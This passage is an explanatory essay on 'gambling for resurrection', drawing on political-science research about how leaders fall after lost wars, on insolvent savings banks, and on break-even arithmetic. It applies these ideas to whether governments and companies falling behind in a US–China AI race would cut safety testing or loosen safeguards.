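# Gambling for resurrection: would leaders who fall behind in an AI race take desperate risks?

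## How leaders lose office, and what an AI race is

In political science, a leader gambles for resurrection when he picks a risky course with poor average results because the safe course would ruin him. The standard example is a ruler who is losing a war and expects prison or death after defeat. He may fight on, however much that harms his country, because he prefers a small chance of escaping punishment to no chance.

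Politicians and executives in the United States now speak of artificial intelligence as a race with China. Research on war suggests a reason to worry about that race. A leader who loses a war may lose his life, and if losing an AI race threatens a leader in a similar way, a government that falls behind might take risks with a dangerous technology that it would have refused while it was level. In July 2025, Donald Trump declared that America was going to win, at an event called "Winning the AI Race", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*. A president who promises victory has something to lose if it does not come. How much he has to lose is a separate question, and the research on war has fairly exact terms for it.

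### Leaving office, and what comes after

Regular removal is losing office under a country's own rules, as in an electoral defeat, a term limit or a voluntary retirement. Winston Churchill lost office this way in July 1945, when his party lost the British general election, and he went on to lead the opposition. Irregular removal is losing office against those rules, usually by force, as in a coup, a revolt, an assassination or a foreign invasion. Zine Ben Ali, the dictator of Tunisia, lost power this way in January 2011, when he fled the country after weeks of protests.

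*Which Way Out?*, by the political scientist Goemans (2008), applied this distinction to 2,130 leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003. Goemans counted 1,319 regular removals and roughly 500 irregular ones. Foreign forces carried out only 43 of the irregular removals, so the threat of a violent removal comes mainly from within a leader's own country.

*Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes the data set of leaders on which much of this research relies. The data set has a separate category for removal by another state, but only for direct intervention, such as a successful invasion. Salvador Allende in Chile and Mohammad Mossadegh in Iran count as ordinary irregular removals because domestic forces overthrew them, even if another government was involved in the coup. In his own paper, Goemans counts removal by either foreign or domestic force as irregular,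 which is simpler and causes no problems here.

Post-tenure fate is what happens to a leader after he leaves office, whether safety, exile, prison or death. Researchers record the worst thing that happens to him within a year of his departure, counting refuge in a foreign embassy as exile and house arrest as prison. They use a one-year limit so that the punishment reflects what the leader did in power rather than afterwards. The drawback is that a leader whose successors put him on trial three years later is recorded as safe.

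What happens to leaders after they lose office depends heavily on how they leave. About 8 per cent of those who left by regular means suffered exile, prison or death, against 80 per cent of those who left by irregular means. Wim Kok resigned as Dutch prime minister over his country's responsibility in the Srebrenica massacre, a grave foreign-policy failure, and then took well-paid seats on the boards of several large companies. Goemans and colleagues contrast him with Saddam Hussein, who could not expect a comfortable life after losing office.

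Much earlier work assumed that leaders choose policies to stay in office, as if losing it were the worst that could happen to them. Goemans argues that they also care about how they would lose it, because that strongly affects what happens to them afterwards. Evidence that a setback in AI could lose a president the next election is therefore not enough to show that the president would take desperate risks, since a president who loses an election and retires to write his memoirs is in Kok's position.

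### Who can remove the leader

In a democracy, voters can remove the leader, and in many democracies the legislature or the leader's own party can too. They do it on a known schedule or by a known procedure, and the loser normally returns to private life.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and sorted them by who controls policy, the choice of leader and the security services. In a party-based regime, a ruling party controls these, and its senior figures can sometimes replace the leader while the regime survives. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership removed him this way in October 1964 and gave him a pension. In a personalist regime, such as Libya under Muammar Gaddafi, one person controls appointments, the security services and policy, and no party or junta can check him. A military ruler may be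 a strongman or may answer to other officers. To tell which, Geddes and colleagues asked, among other things, whether he had had fellow officers killed or jailed.

Weeks (2012) argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* that institutions in certain dictatorships let insiders hold the leader to account for his foreign policy, and that civilian insiders are more sceptical of military force than officers are. In having to answer to others for his foreign policy, the head of a party-based regime is more like a prime minister than like Gaddafi.

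Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death on losing power, against 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. They argue that a fallen leader's former allies decide his fate if the regime survives, but his enemies decide it if the regime collapses with him, and personalist regimes tend to collapse with their founder. When democracy replaced a party-based regime, 80 per cent of the ousted leaders escaped punishment, but only 36 per cent did when it replaced a personalist one. A personalist ruler has usually left no strong party or professional army that could enforce a promise of immunity.

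The research on losing wars uses a different division. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, separates democracies and dictatorships from the mixed regimes between them, which exclude many people from power but cannot fully repress them. Imperial Germany, with an elected parliament and a government that answered to the Kaiser, is the usual example. Geddes and colleagues found that personalist regimes usually score as somewhat more democratic than party-based ones on the standard scale from autocracy to democracy, so "personalist" does not mean "most autocratic". A ruler whom no colleague can check may therefore govern a country whose institutions are mixed.

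The United States is a democracy whose president faces a term limit. China has been ruled by the Chinese Communist Party since 1949 and is, on paper, a party-based regime. But the regime data stop in 2010, two years before Xi Jinping took over the party, so they cannot show whether his rule has become personalist. The distinction matters because the figures for the two types of regime, 37 and 69 per cent, are far apart.

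### What racing consists of

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to reach more capable AI first, in which a competitor can move faster by being less cautious. The laggard is whoever is behind at a given time.

The most visible way to race is to spend money, mainly on computing power. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology executive who thinks much of this money is misdirected, puts the capital commitments of American technology firms at over $800 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. That figure covers money committed, not money already spent. A competitor can also shorten testing, in which developers and outside examiners try to find out what a model can do and how it fails. It can deploy a model earlier, giving it to customers or soldiers while doubts remain. And it can weaken safeguards, which here means refusing dangerous requests, limiting who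 gets access, monitoring what the system does and protecting it against theft.

Governments themselves control some of the steps that delay a model's use or release. According to Graylin, accrediting a model for American national-security use can take more than twelve months, and the Chinese government reviews models before their public release. A head of government in a hurry could shorten either process without changing the model itself.

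A government that doubles its computing budget risks money, while a government or company that skips tests or loosens safeguards puts part of the danger on people who had no say. Only the second kind of behaviour is relevant to desperate acceleration, which is speeding up by accepting risks that the same leader would refuse if the country were level or ahead. Fast development by a country that is behind is weak evidence of desperation, because its leader might have moved just as fast and as carelessly if the country had been ahead.

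Releasing models early is also a less certain way to win than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on the inputs to development, such as computing power, from longer safety tests before a finished model's public release. Longer tests don't slow progress inside the laboratory, and they deprive followers of new models to learn from, for instance through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If such copying saves Chinese developers six months and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, the gap may hardly change. This suggests that a leader who rushes models out to stay ahead partly helps the competitor behind him.

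### Presidents and chief executives

Heads of government and heads of companies both decide how fast to go in an AI race, but they face different punishments. A head of government can lose office, regularly or irregularly, and may be punished further afterwards. The head of a company that falls behind can lose customers, investors and his job, and the company can fail or be taken over by a rival. He would not go to prison for falling behind, as he might for fraud. This is an inference from how companies ordinarily work, though it seems a safe one.

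Companies can disappear much more easily than countries can. Graylin describes Chinese developers as competing with one another just to survive. A founder with a few months of cash left may expect his firm to fail if he is cautious. His choice then somewhat resembles the war leader's gamble, though he personally has far less to lose.

Private companies build the leading models in both the United States and China, so heads of government don't command the work directly, as a wartime ruler would, and have to influence it through money, regulation, procurement and access to chips. Graylin says that neither Washington nor Beijing had any significant idea of what the Chinese company DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025, though he adds that the Chinese state can direct its firms when it sees critical interests at stake. A president afraid of losing office would therefore have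 to work through a company to change how models are tested. Companies also influence governments. Axios reported in 2025 that the talk of beating China came largely from inside the industry, which had a direct line to the White House. Executives who warn that the country must not slow down are also describing what suits their firms.

### The competitors in late 2026

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. China has the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The American companies are ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI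 runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months, and ChinaTalk estimates six to seven. Tom's Hardware thinks the gap could reach nine months as Washington tightens the rules on renting chips abroad and American companies defend against distillation.

Not everyone agrees. Graylin, writing in spring 2026, put China two to three months behind the United States. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap in September, with both countries still racing while voicing concern about the risks. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. That figure must measure something different from the Artificial Analysis index, on which the best Chinese model is 28 per cent below the best American one. China Daily is state-run and has a reason to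 prefer a small gap. But 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk both argue that the United States has more room to slow down than people think, and a larger gap supports their argument. The best current estimate seems to be around half a year, with a wide margin of error.

By that measure China is behind, and it has far less computing power to catch up with, since 80,000 Hours puts the United States' AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. China leads on some other measures. Graylin points out that it accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations, and he thinks the spread of AI through an economy matters more than who has the best model this month. The country in front also feels pressed for time. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and concluded that "every month counts".

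No study appears to have tested directly whether the argument about leaders who are losing wars also applies to an AI race, so the answer depends on three narrower questions. First, does the argument hold for war, where there is a century of leaders to study? Second, do its premises hold for AI, where a leader who falls behind may lose prestige or economic growth but stay in office? Third, if they don't, can being behind still make leaders reckless for reasons other than a threat to their office?

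## The gamble for resurrection and its premises

Economists wrote about banks gambling for resurrection before political scientists wrote about war leaders doing it. The incentive is easier to see in banks because only money is at stake.

### Insolvent banks

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mostly for houses. By the early 1980s, many owed more than their assets were worth. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, describe how rising interest rates had wiped out the industry's net worth at market prices. Regulators closed or merged some of the worst cases but let many other insolvent thrifts stay open.

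The owner of an open but insolvent thrift had two protections. Limited liability capped his losses at what he had invested, which he had already lost. And his savers had no reason to withdraw their money, because federal deposit insurance would repay them if the thrift failed.

Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If it closes, the owner gets nothing and the insurance fund pays $5 million. The owner could instead put the money into a property scheme that has a 20 per cent chance of raising the assets to $115 million and an 80 per cent chance of cutting them to $70 million. The scheme is a bad investment, since it leaves assets worth $79 million on average. But the owner keeps $15 million if it succeeds and still gets nothing if it fails, so he gains $3 million on average. The fund's expected loss rises from $5 million to $24 million.

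The owner takes the bad investment because there is a limit to how much he can suffer and he has already reached it, so a worse failure would not leave him any worse off.

Leaving such owners in charge was expensive. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, 415 thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1982. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, whereas the whole crisis cost about $160 billion. Gambling can't account for all the difference, since falling property prices and fraud also ruined thrifts later in the decade.

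Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, doubt that many of these thrifts were gambling. A lender who hopes that a risky loan will be repaid still checks the borrower, but many thrifts didn't have borrowers fill in loan applications. Akerlof and Romer argue that owners who could pay themselves more than the thrift was worth took the money and let the thrift fail, because this was a surer gain than gambling. Similarly, a ruler who expects to lose power can move money abroad and arrange a refuge, so gambling may not be his best option.

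### The leader as an agent

In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) apply the idea to war. They treat the head of government as an agent, someone who acts on behalf of others. His principal is the group that can keep or remove him, which may be voters or a smaller set of backers.

The leader knows much more about a foreign conflict than his constituents do. They worry that he will fight too readily or stay out when he ought to act. But they can't see his motives, and they are usually too uncertain to judge whether a decision was sensible when he made it. So they judge him by the result, and remove him if the conflict ends badly.

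This rule discourages leaders from starting foolish wars. But a leader who made the best possible decision in a difficult case may lose office through bad luck, and his constituents may lose someone who was good at the job. Most important here, if a war has gone so badly that stopping now would get the leader removed, he gains nothing by stopping, so he continues a war that well-informed constituents would end.

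For example, suppose the country's position before the war is 0, and voters remove any leader whose war ends below −20. The country is now at −40. Another offensive has a one-in-four chance of restoring its position to 0 and a three-in-four chance of leaving it at −100. The average result would be −75, so voters who knew the odds would stop at −40. But the leader is certain to lose office if he stops and has a one-in-four chance of keeping it if he attacks, so he attacks.

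The voters could avoid this by tolerating any result down to −50, because the leader could then stop safely at −40. But he would have known from the start that he could begin a reckless war, lose 40 points and stay in office, so the voters would deter fewer reckless wars. Downs and Rocke conclude that the mechanism constituents need to deter adventures also produces the gambling, which can therefore arise with sensible voters and an ordinarily ambitious leader.

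Goemans and Fey (2008) reach a related result in *Risky but Rational*. In their model, a leader must keep the loyalty of some fraction of the people who have a say in choosing him, and their loyalty depends on the outcome of an international conflict. That requirement shapes how much risk he is willing to take, so he may take risks even without a taste for danger.

In Downs and Rocke's argument, the sanction is removal from office, so a prime minister who is about to lose power has as much reason to gamble as a dictator who will be killed when he loses it. If leaders also care about what happens to them after office, as Goemans argues, the prime minister has less reason to gamble than the dictator, provided that a failed gamble would put his comfortable retirement at risk.

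### Five premises

Five premises are needed for a leader to gamble for resurrection:

1. If he stops now, he will lose office, and perhaps his freedom or his life.
2. If he goes on and fails, his punishment will be no worse.
3. He believes both of these things.
4. He has some course open to him with a real chance of reversing the situation.
5. Nobody who wants to stop him is able to.

The risk a leader takes by ending a losing war depends partly on whether he is culpable, meaning that supporters or opponents hold him responsible for starting or running the failing policy. A successor who inherits the war can make peace and blame his predecessor, so he should find it easier to stop.

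The premise that failure brings no worse punishment is the hardest of the five to satisfy. A ruler's colleagues might merely retire him after a disappointing peace, but an enemy who captures his capital might hang him. If so, he still has a great deal to lose by fighting on. Some of Goemans's own evidence counts against this premise.

A leader acts on what he believes will happen to him, even if he is wrong. If his rivals sincerely offer him a safe retirement but he doesn't trust them, he will behave as though they had offered nothing. An overconfident ruler may expect to survive a bad peace and see no need to gamble, even while his colleagues plan his arrest. This makes the argument hard to test, because researchers can find out what happened to fallen leaders much more easily than what those leaders expected.

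A war leader's chance of reversal might be a new offensive, a new weapon or a new ally. If he has no such chance, continuing the war only postpones his fall. He may still prefer to fight on for another year in office, but then he is delaying rather than gambling. A leader's refusal to make peace is therefore weak evidence of gambling unless he also took risks that he could have avoided.

The thrifts show that people with the power to stop a gamble may not use it. Romer and Weingast blame Congress, which kept the insurance fund short of money and intervened when regulators proposed a tougher policy. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, describes a similar failure in Ohio. State examiners found in 1980 that Home State Savings Bank was lending far too much to one securities firm. Losses were still small, and the examiners recommended strong and immediate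 action, but successive state superintendents chose to wait. The bank closed in 1985, after losing $145 million on that firm. Kane argues that the officials served their own careers by hiding the problem and leaving it to their successors. A leader's colleagues may be in a similar position, since ministers who expect to fall with him have little reason to stop him.

Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, is more optimistic about this for wars in which a leader pursues aims that the public doesn't share. The leader can continue such a war only while he can plausibly claim that it serves the country, and people gradually learn from the fighting whether it does. Beyond a certain point they ignore his orders, overrule him or replace him. Weisiger thinks this happens sooner when the fighting is intense, so these wars can be long or intense but not both.

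Wars that were both long and intense make up 10 per cent of wars over the past two centuries but account for 86 per cent of battle deaths. Weisiger attributes these wars mainly to commitment problems, in which one side can't trust the other to keep a peace agreement. If he is right, leaders' private gambles explain some wars that should have ended earlier, but not the deadliest ones.

### The break-even probability

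A short formula shows how the first two premises work together. Let V be the value to the leader of success, S the value of stopping now, and F the value of going on and failing. If p is the chance of success, going on is worth pV + (1 − p)F to him on average. Setting this equal to S and solving for p gives the break-even probability, the lowest chance of success at which the risky course is as good for the leader as the safe one:

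p* = (S − F) / (V − F)

The numerator is what the leader loses if he continues and fails instead of stopping. The denominator is the difference in value to him between success and failure.

Suppose a war leader values staying in office at 10, a safe retirement at 4 and a punished exit, such as prison or death, at −10. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between these invented numbers matter, since doubling all three or adding the same amount to each would leave p* unchanged.

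| If he stops | If he goes on and fails | S | F | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Punishment | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Even odds of punishment or safe retirement | Punishment | −3 | −10 | 0.35 |
| Safe retirement | Punishment | 4 | −10 | 0.7 |
| Safe retirement | Safe retirement | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A leader who expects punishment either way has a break-even probability of 0/20, or zero, so he should take any chance of success, however small. One who could retire safely has a break-even probability of 14/20, or 0.7, so he should refuse any offensive with a lower chance of success, even one that is more likely than not to succeed. A 50 percent chance of punishment for stopping would halve the chance of success he requires.

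This calculation leaves out the country's interests. In the earlier example the country stood at −40, could recover to 0 and could fall to −100, so its break-even probability was 60/100, or 0.6. An offensive with a one-in-four chance of success is much too risky for the country, but a leader who expects punishment either way will order it. The leader who could retire safely would refuse an offensive with a 65 per cent chance of success, although the country would gain from it on average. Downs and Rocke's constituents also worry about such overly passive leaders.

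In the last row of the table, a leader who will retire safely whether he stops or fails also has a break-even probability of zero. So the argument requires only that failing leaves the leader no worse off than stopping, not that he faces prison or death.

But leaders also care about other things, such as their soldiers' lives or their place in history. Suppose these concerns lower a leader's payoff from going on by 2 points, whatever the outcome. That adds 2 to the top of the fraction, so the break-even probability is 2/20, or 10 per cent, for the leader who expects punishment either way, and 2/6, or 33 per cent, for the leader who expects a safe retirement either way. Severe punishment therefore still makes a leader readier to gamble even when failure adds nothing to it, because he has more to escape from and his scruples count for less by comparison. This follows from the arithmetic, and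 real leaders may not weigh things so neatly.

### Other reasons to start or prolong a war

Gambling for resurrection is often confused with diversionary war, but a leader who gambles for resurrection needs to win, or at least do well enough to keep his job. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare defines the diversionary incentive as a temptation to spark an international crisis to rally support at home. The leader benefits from the crisis itself, before anyone has won. George W. Bush's approval rating rose by 35 points after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

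The large body of research on diversionary war is a poor guide to whether leaders gamble. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, point out that the theory concerns leaders who want to keep office, while most of the studies analyse countries. The danger of losing office may lead to conflict, and conflict may change that danger, but almost none of the studies allow for both effects.

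A ruler can also gain from a war without winning it. Chiozza and Goemans (2011) argue that leaders who expect to be removed by force have little to lose and much to gain from international conflict, while the reverse is true of leaders who expect a regular removal. One of the gains comes from what they call fighting for survival, in which a ruler who fears a coup sends the generals and units he distrusts to the front, far from the capital, where some of them may die. This makes him safer even if his army makes no progress. If he instead needs success on the battlefield to keep office, he is gambling for survival, which amounts to gambling for resurrection. A ruler in danger who goes to war may therefore be taking a smaller personal risk than it seems.

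Sunk-cost reasoning, which means continuing because of what one has already lost, can also prolong a losing war. A government may fight on, for example, so that its dead soldiers will not have died in vain. A leader who gambles for resurrection cares only about what will happen to him from now on, so a trustworthy promise of safety should persuade him to stop. That promise would not persuade a leader who is fighting on for the sake of the dead.

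Another explanation is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and seek them when they stand to lose. Many people would rather take an 80 per cent chance of losing $4,000 than lose $3,000 for certain, although the gamble costs them $3,200 on average. A leader who thinks this way might gamble even though failure would hurt him much more than stopping.

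In the example of the leader who could retire safely, this effect is much smaller than that of truncated punishment. If the same numbers are plain outcomes and he measures them from the office he now holds, success is no loss, retirement is a loss of 6 and punishment is a loss of 20. Tversky and Kahneman later estimated that people feel a loss of x roughly as x to the power 0.88. On that curve, his break-even probability falls from 0.7 to about 0.65, leaving aside the theory's further claim that people misjudge probabilities. If he also expected punishment for stopping, it would fall to zero, and he would be willing to try almost anything.

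Real cases don't always fit only one of these headings. In April 1982 Argentina's military government, led by Leopoldo Galtieri, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. The economy was in crisis and Argentines were protesting against the government, so the invasion looks like a diversion, though scholars dispute that motive. Britain then sent a fleet to take the islands back. Galtieri already had a burst of patriotic support, and if that was all he wanted, he could have looked for a way to withdraw. But he had claimed the islands in front of cheering crowds and could hardly give them up and stay in office, so his decision to fight looks more like a gamble for resurrection.

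Both descriptions may be right at different moments. Invading probably made retreat more dangerous for Galtieri, so the diversion may have created the conditions for the gamble. A simpler explanation is that he didn't expect Britain to fight and realised his mistake too late to escape it. His forces surrendered in June, and he lost power within days.

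## What happens to leaders after defeat in war

Galtieri's fall fits the argument, but one case can't show whether leaders usually fall after a defeat, or whether they end up worse off than if they had stayed out of the war or backed down. If most leaders stay in power after losing a war, they have no need to gamble. And if defeat brings a punishment they would otherwise have escaped, gambling is dangerous and should tempt fewer of them.

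### Two ways of falling

The broadest evidence comes from Goemans, who studied 2,130 leaders of 164 countries. He split each leader's time in office into calendar years, for a total of 10,938 observations. For each year he recorded whether the leader was in an international crisis or a war, who had started it and how it had ended. He also accounted for regime type, how the leader had come to power, and the country's wealth, growth, trade and population.

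He analysed these observations with a competing-risks model, a method suited to medical studies in which patients can die of more than one disease. If a patient in a heart disease study dies of cancer after four years, the researchers know only that he survived heart disease for at least four years. They count him as a survivor for those years and then drop him from the calculation. Goemans treats a prime minister who loses an election after four years in the same way, as someone who avoided a coup for four years. This lets him estimate the risks of regular and irregular removal separately.

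Studies that treat all exits from office alike can miss a great deal, because the same factor may raise the risk of one kind of exit and lower the risk of another. Parliamentary democracies replace their leaders often but rarely by force. A prime minister who came to power by regular means and stays at peace has roughly a 90 per cent chance of regular removal within five years and a 5 per cent chance of irregular removal.

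The method assumes that the two risks are independent, meaning that a leader who leaves office in one way was no closer than anyone else to leaving in the other. Statistical tests supported this assumption, but it must sometimes be false. For example, a president who retires early because he has heard that his generals are plotting will probably be counted as retiring voluntarily.

### What a lost war costs

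Defeat in war makes irregular removal much more likely. The table gives Goemans's estimates for leaders who took power irregularly, for instance in a coup. It compares those who stay at peace with those who start and lose a war in their first year.

| Regime | Risk within one year, at peace | Within one year, after a lost war | Within five years, at peace | Within five years, after a lost war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
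| Parliamentary democracy | 3% | 9% | 8% | 19% |
| Presidential democracy | 6% | 15% | 14% | 30% |
| Autocracy | 9% | 24% | 21% | 43% |
| Mixed regime | 15% | 37% | 33% | 62% |

For the leader of a mixed regime, defeat raises the risk from 15 to 37 per cent within a year and from 33 to 62 per cent within five. (One sentence of the 2008 draft says that defeat decreases this risk, which must be a slip, since the paper's estimates and conclusions show an increase.) The five-year figures are less secure than the one-year ones because Goemans assumed, rather than measured, how quickly the effect of a defeat fades. He took it to be half as strong in the second year, a third as strong in the third and so on.

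These leaders were already in unusual danger. A mixed-regime leader who took power by regular means and stays at peace has a risk of only about 4.5 per cent in his first year.

Goemans gives several reasons why defeat leads to coups. Defeat persuades many people at once that the leader is incompetent, and each can see that the others agree, so plotters can expect support. Officers who fought badly fear for their careers if the government reorganises the army. A peace treaty may also limit the army's size, which gives them another reason to seize power. After Greece lost its war with Turkey in 1922, rebellious officers forced King Constantine I into exile, and a firing squad shot five of his former ministers and the army's commander. Sometimes the foreign enemy removes the leader.

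Leaders who lose office in this way usually suffer for it. Of those removed irregularly, for whatever reason, 41 per cent went into exile within a year, 22 per cent went to prison and 18 per cent lost their lives. Of the 1,298 who left by regular means and whose fate Goemans could establish, 5 per cent went into exile, 2 per cent went to prison and one was killed.

Voters seem to punish defeat less than officers do. Goemans found that defeat had no significant effect on the risk of regular removal, and victory doesn't guarantee re-election. George H. W. Bush won the Gulf War in 1991 and lost the presidency the following year. Goemans suspects that plotters remove defeated leaders before any regular procedure can. However, his estimates of regular removal are very imprecise, so they are weak evidence that voters don't care about lost wars.

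Losing a crisis is much less dangerous for a leader than losing a war. If the mixed-regime leader in the table starts an international crisis and loses it without a full-scale war, his risk of irregular removal over five years is 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if he stays at peace. In the first year, his risk is slightly lower than in peacetime, because leaders who start a conflict are temporarily safer from coups. Falling behind in AI is probably a milder setback than backing down in a military crisis, so by analogy the figures for lost wars are likely to overstate its danger to a leader.

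### Whether defeat leaves a leader worse off

Downs and Rocke assumed that a leader who is going to lose office anyway has nothing more to lose from a defeat. Goemans regards his results as a refutation. If losing a war more than doubles a leader's risk of a coup, and most leaders ousted in coups end up in exile, in prison or dead, then defeat leaves even a leader who was going to lose office worse off.

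Yet on the same page Goemans writes that leaders who fear an irregular removal face truncated punishment, so a gamble might be worthwhile for them. Both claims can be true if they concern leaders in different degrees of danger. A ruler with a 95 per cent risk of falling this year has almost nothing to lose, because defeat can raise that risk by at most five points, whereas a ruler with a 15 per cent risk of a coup still has a great deal to lose.

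The break-even formula shows how near to ruin a leader has to be before a desperate war makes sense. Suppose a mixed-regime leader cares only about avoiding an irregular removal this year. His chance of avoiding it is about 85 per cent if he stays at peace, 63 per cent if he starts a war and loses, and 98 per cent if he starts one and wins. His break-even probability of winning is therefore (0.85 − 0.63) / (0.98 − 0.63), or about 0.63. He should start a war only if his chance of winning is higher than that, so these figures don't justify a war he will probably lose.

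The first row of the next table shows this leader. The other rows are extrapolated to leaders in greater danger, on the assumption that war changes their risk by the same factors. At any given moment, defeat makes a coup about 2.9 times as likely as in peacetime, and victory makes it about a tenth as likely.

| Risk of irregular removal this year, at peace | If he starts a war and loses | If he starts a war and wins | Break-even probability |
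|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 37% | 2% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 87% | 7% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 99% | 16% | 0.23 |
| 95% | almost 100% | 27% | 0.07 |

A leader with an even chance of losing power still needs nearly an even chance of victory for a gamble to be attractive. A gamble that will probably fail becomes attractive only when he is almost certain to lose power otherwise. So Downs and Rocke's assumption holds approximately for a small group of leaders who are already close to removal, but not for most others.

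Even this may make war look too attractive. Goemans's estimate of the benefit of victory is too uncertain to show that winning reduces the risk of a coup at all, and a leader who gains nothing from winning has no reason to gamble. A draw also appears to protect a leader about as well as a victory does, though this estimate is uncertain too. If it is right, a leader only needs to avoid defeat and has good reason to take a draw while one is still possible.

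The refutation also doesn't settle the question for leaders who are already losing a war. Goemans compares leaders who lost a war with leaders who stayed at peace, which is the right comparison for a leader deciding whether to start one. A leader who is already losing has to choose between accepting a limited defeat now and risking a worse one later. These estimates put all defeats in one category, so they can't be used to tell whether a catastrophic defeat brings a heavier punishment than a modest one. If most leaders already lose their office and their freedom after a modest defeat, the second premise may hold in the middle of a war even though it fails at the start.

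### Rulers who survive defeat

Some rulers lose wars and stay in power for years. Saddam Hussein's army was driven out of Kuwait in 1991, but he crushed the uprisings that followed and ruled Iraq until the American-led invasion of 2003. Muammar Gaddafi lost a war in Chad in 1987 and governed Libya for another 24 years, until rebels killed him.

Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, explain such cases by whether a country's institutions allow anyone to remove the leader, which varies a great deal among dictatorships. They found that the outcome of a war affects how long culpable leaders stay in office if they govern democracies or are dictators whom others can readily remove. Among dictators who are harder to remove, the outcome made no difference, whether or not they were culpable.

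This doesn't contradict the high risk that Goemans found for defeated autocrats. His autocracies include both rulers who answer to a party and rulers who answer to nobody, so the risk, which averages 24 per cent in the first year, could be much higher for some than for others. His mixed regimes probably include personalist rulers too, given how such rulers score in Geddes and colleagues' data.

The two studies are harder to reconcile on democracies. Croco and Weeks find that culpable democratic leaders lose office sooner after a defeat, whereas Goemans finds little sign that defeat affects regular removals, which are how most democratic leaders leave. This may be because Goemans estimates a single effect of defeat for all leaders, whether they were in office when the war began or inherited it. If voters blame only those who were in office at the start, an average over both groups could easily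 miss the effect. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for a president's willingness to gamble, because even if Croco and Weeks are right, a defeated democratic leader will typically stay free after losing his job.

Some confusion about dictators comes from treating the likelihood of punishment and its severity as the same thing. A personalist ruler is hard to remove, so he may be unlikely to be punished for a defeat. But Geddes and colleagues found that a personalist ruler who does fall is nearly twice as likely to be punished as a dominant-party leader who falls (69 against 37 per cent).

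Suppose, using invented figures, that a lost war gives a personalist ruler a one-in-ten chance of losing power and the head of a ruling party a one-in-two chance. The personalist then has about a 7 per cent chance of exile, prison or death, and the party leader about 18 per cent. The personalist is safer overall, even though he faces worse prospects if he loses power. If a disastrous war broke his hold on the army and raised his chance of losing power to one in two, his risk of exile, prison or death would rise to about 35 per cent.

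The same distinction applies to Goemans's mixed-regime leader. If leaders who fall after a lost war suffer the same fates as other leaders who fall irregularly, his 37 per cent risk of removal within a year implies about a 30 per cent risk of punishment, including a 7 per cent risk of death. At peace, the figures would be about 12 and 3 per cent. Defeat is very dangerous for him, but he still has about a 70 per cent chance of escaping punishment in the first year.

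A personalist ruler who expects to survive a bad peace has no need to gamble for resurrection, however terrible his fate would be if he fell. But if he also expects to survive a failed offensive, he may still be reckless, because neither peace nor war threatens him personally and he can follow his own ambitions or bad judgement. Weeks argues that some dictators answer to insiders for their foreign policy, which implies that others answer to no one and so can be reckless. Because their recklessness comes from already being safe, a promise of safe retirement would not reduce it.

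### Who takes the blame

Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, argues that a leader's connection to the start of a war affects both when he decides to end it and how willing his public is to punish him if he loses. She expects people to punish culpable leaders who lose and to spare those who merely inherited the war. She counts a leader as culpable if he was in power when the war began or has political ties to the leader who was. A vice-president who takes over mid-war is culpable, while an opposition leader who wins an election on an anti-war platform is not.

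A leader can be culpable on this definition even if his country was attacked. Sudduth argues in *Who Punishes the Leader?* that people can't easily judge a leader's competence from the fighting alone, because much of it is beyond his control. So they also consider whether he started a war that was hard to win, or failed to prevent one.

Leaders who start wars don't seem to suffer more than leaders whose countries come under attack. In Goemans's estimates, starting a conflict temporarily reduces the risk of a coup by about two-thirds, while coming under attack gives no such protection. A leader who starts a war and loses it is therefore safer than one who loses a war that somebody else started. Attackers may be safer because they choose when to fight, or because they can send disloyal units to the front. But Goemans estimated the effects of starting a war and of losing it separately, so his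 estimates would miss any extra penalty for leaders who do both.

The clearest disagreement about culpability concerns civil wars. Prorok collected data on government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, and found that culpable leaders were more likely to be punished after performing badly than leaders who weren't. Sudduth, who studied attempted coups during civil wars, thinks culpability affects who tries to remove the leader, but not how likely somebody is to try.

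Sierra Leone illustrates her argument. In 1991 Revolutionary United Front rebels invaded and quickly took large areas of the south and east. President Joseph Momoh's army lacked weapons and transport, and he failed to pay or train his soldiers properly. In April 1992 Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers who had seen the fighting themselves overthrew him. Strasser had no connection with Momoh's decisions, so he wasn't culpable, but senior members of his own junta, including the chief of defence staff, removed him too in 1996.

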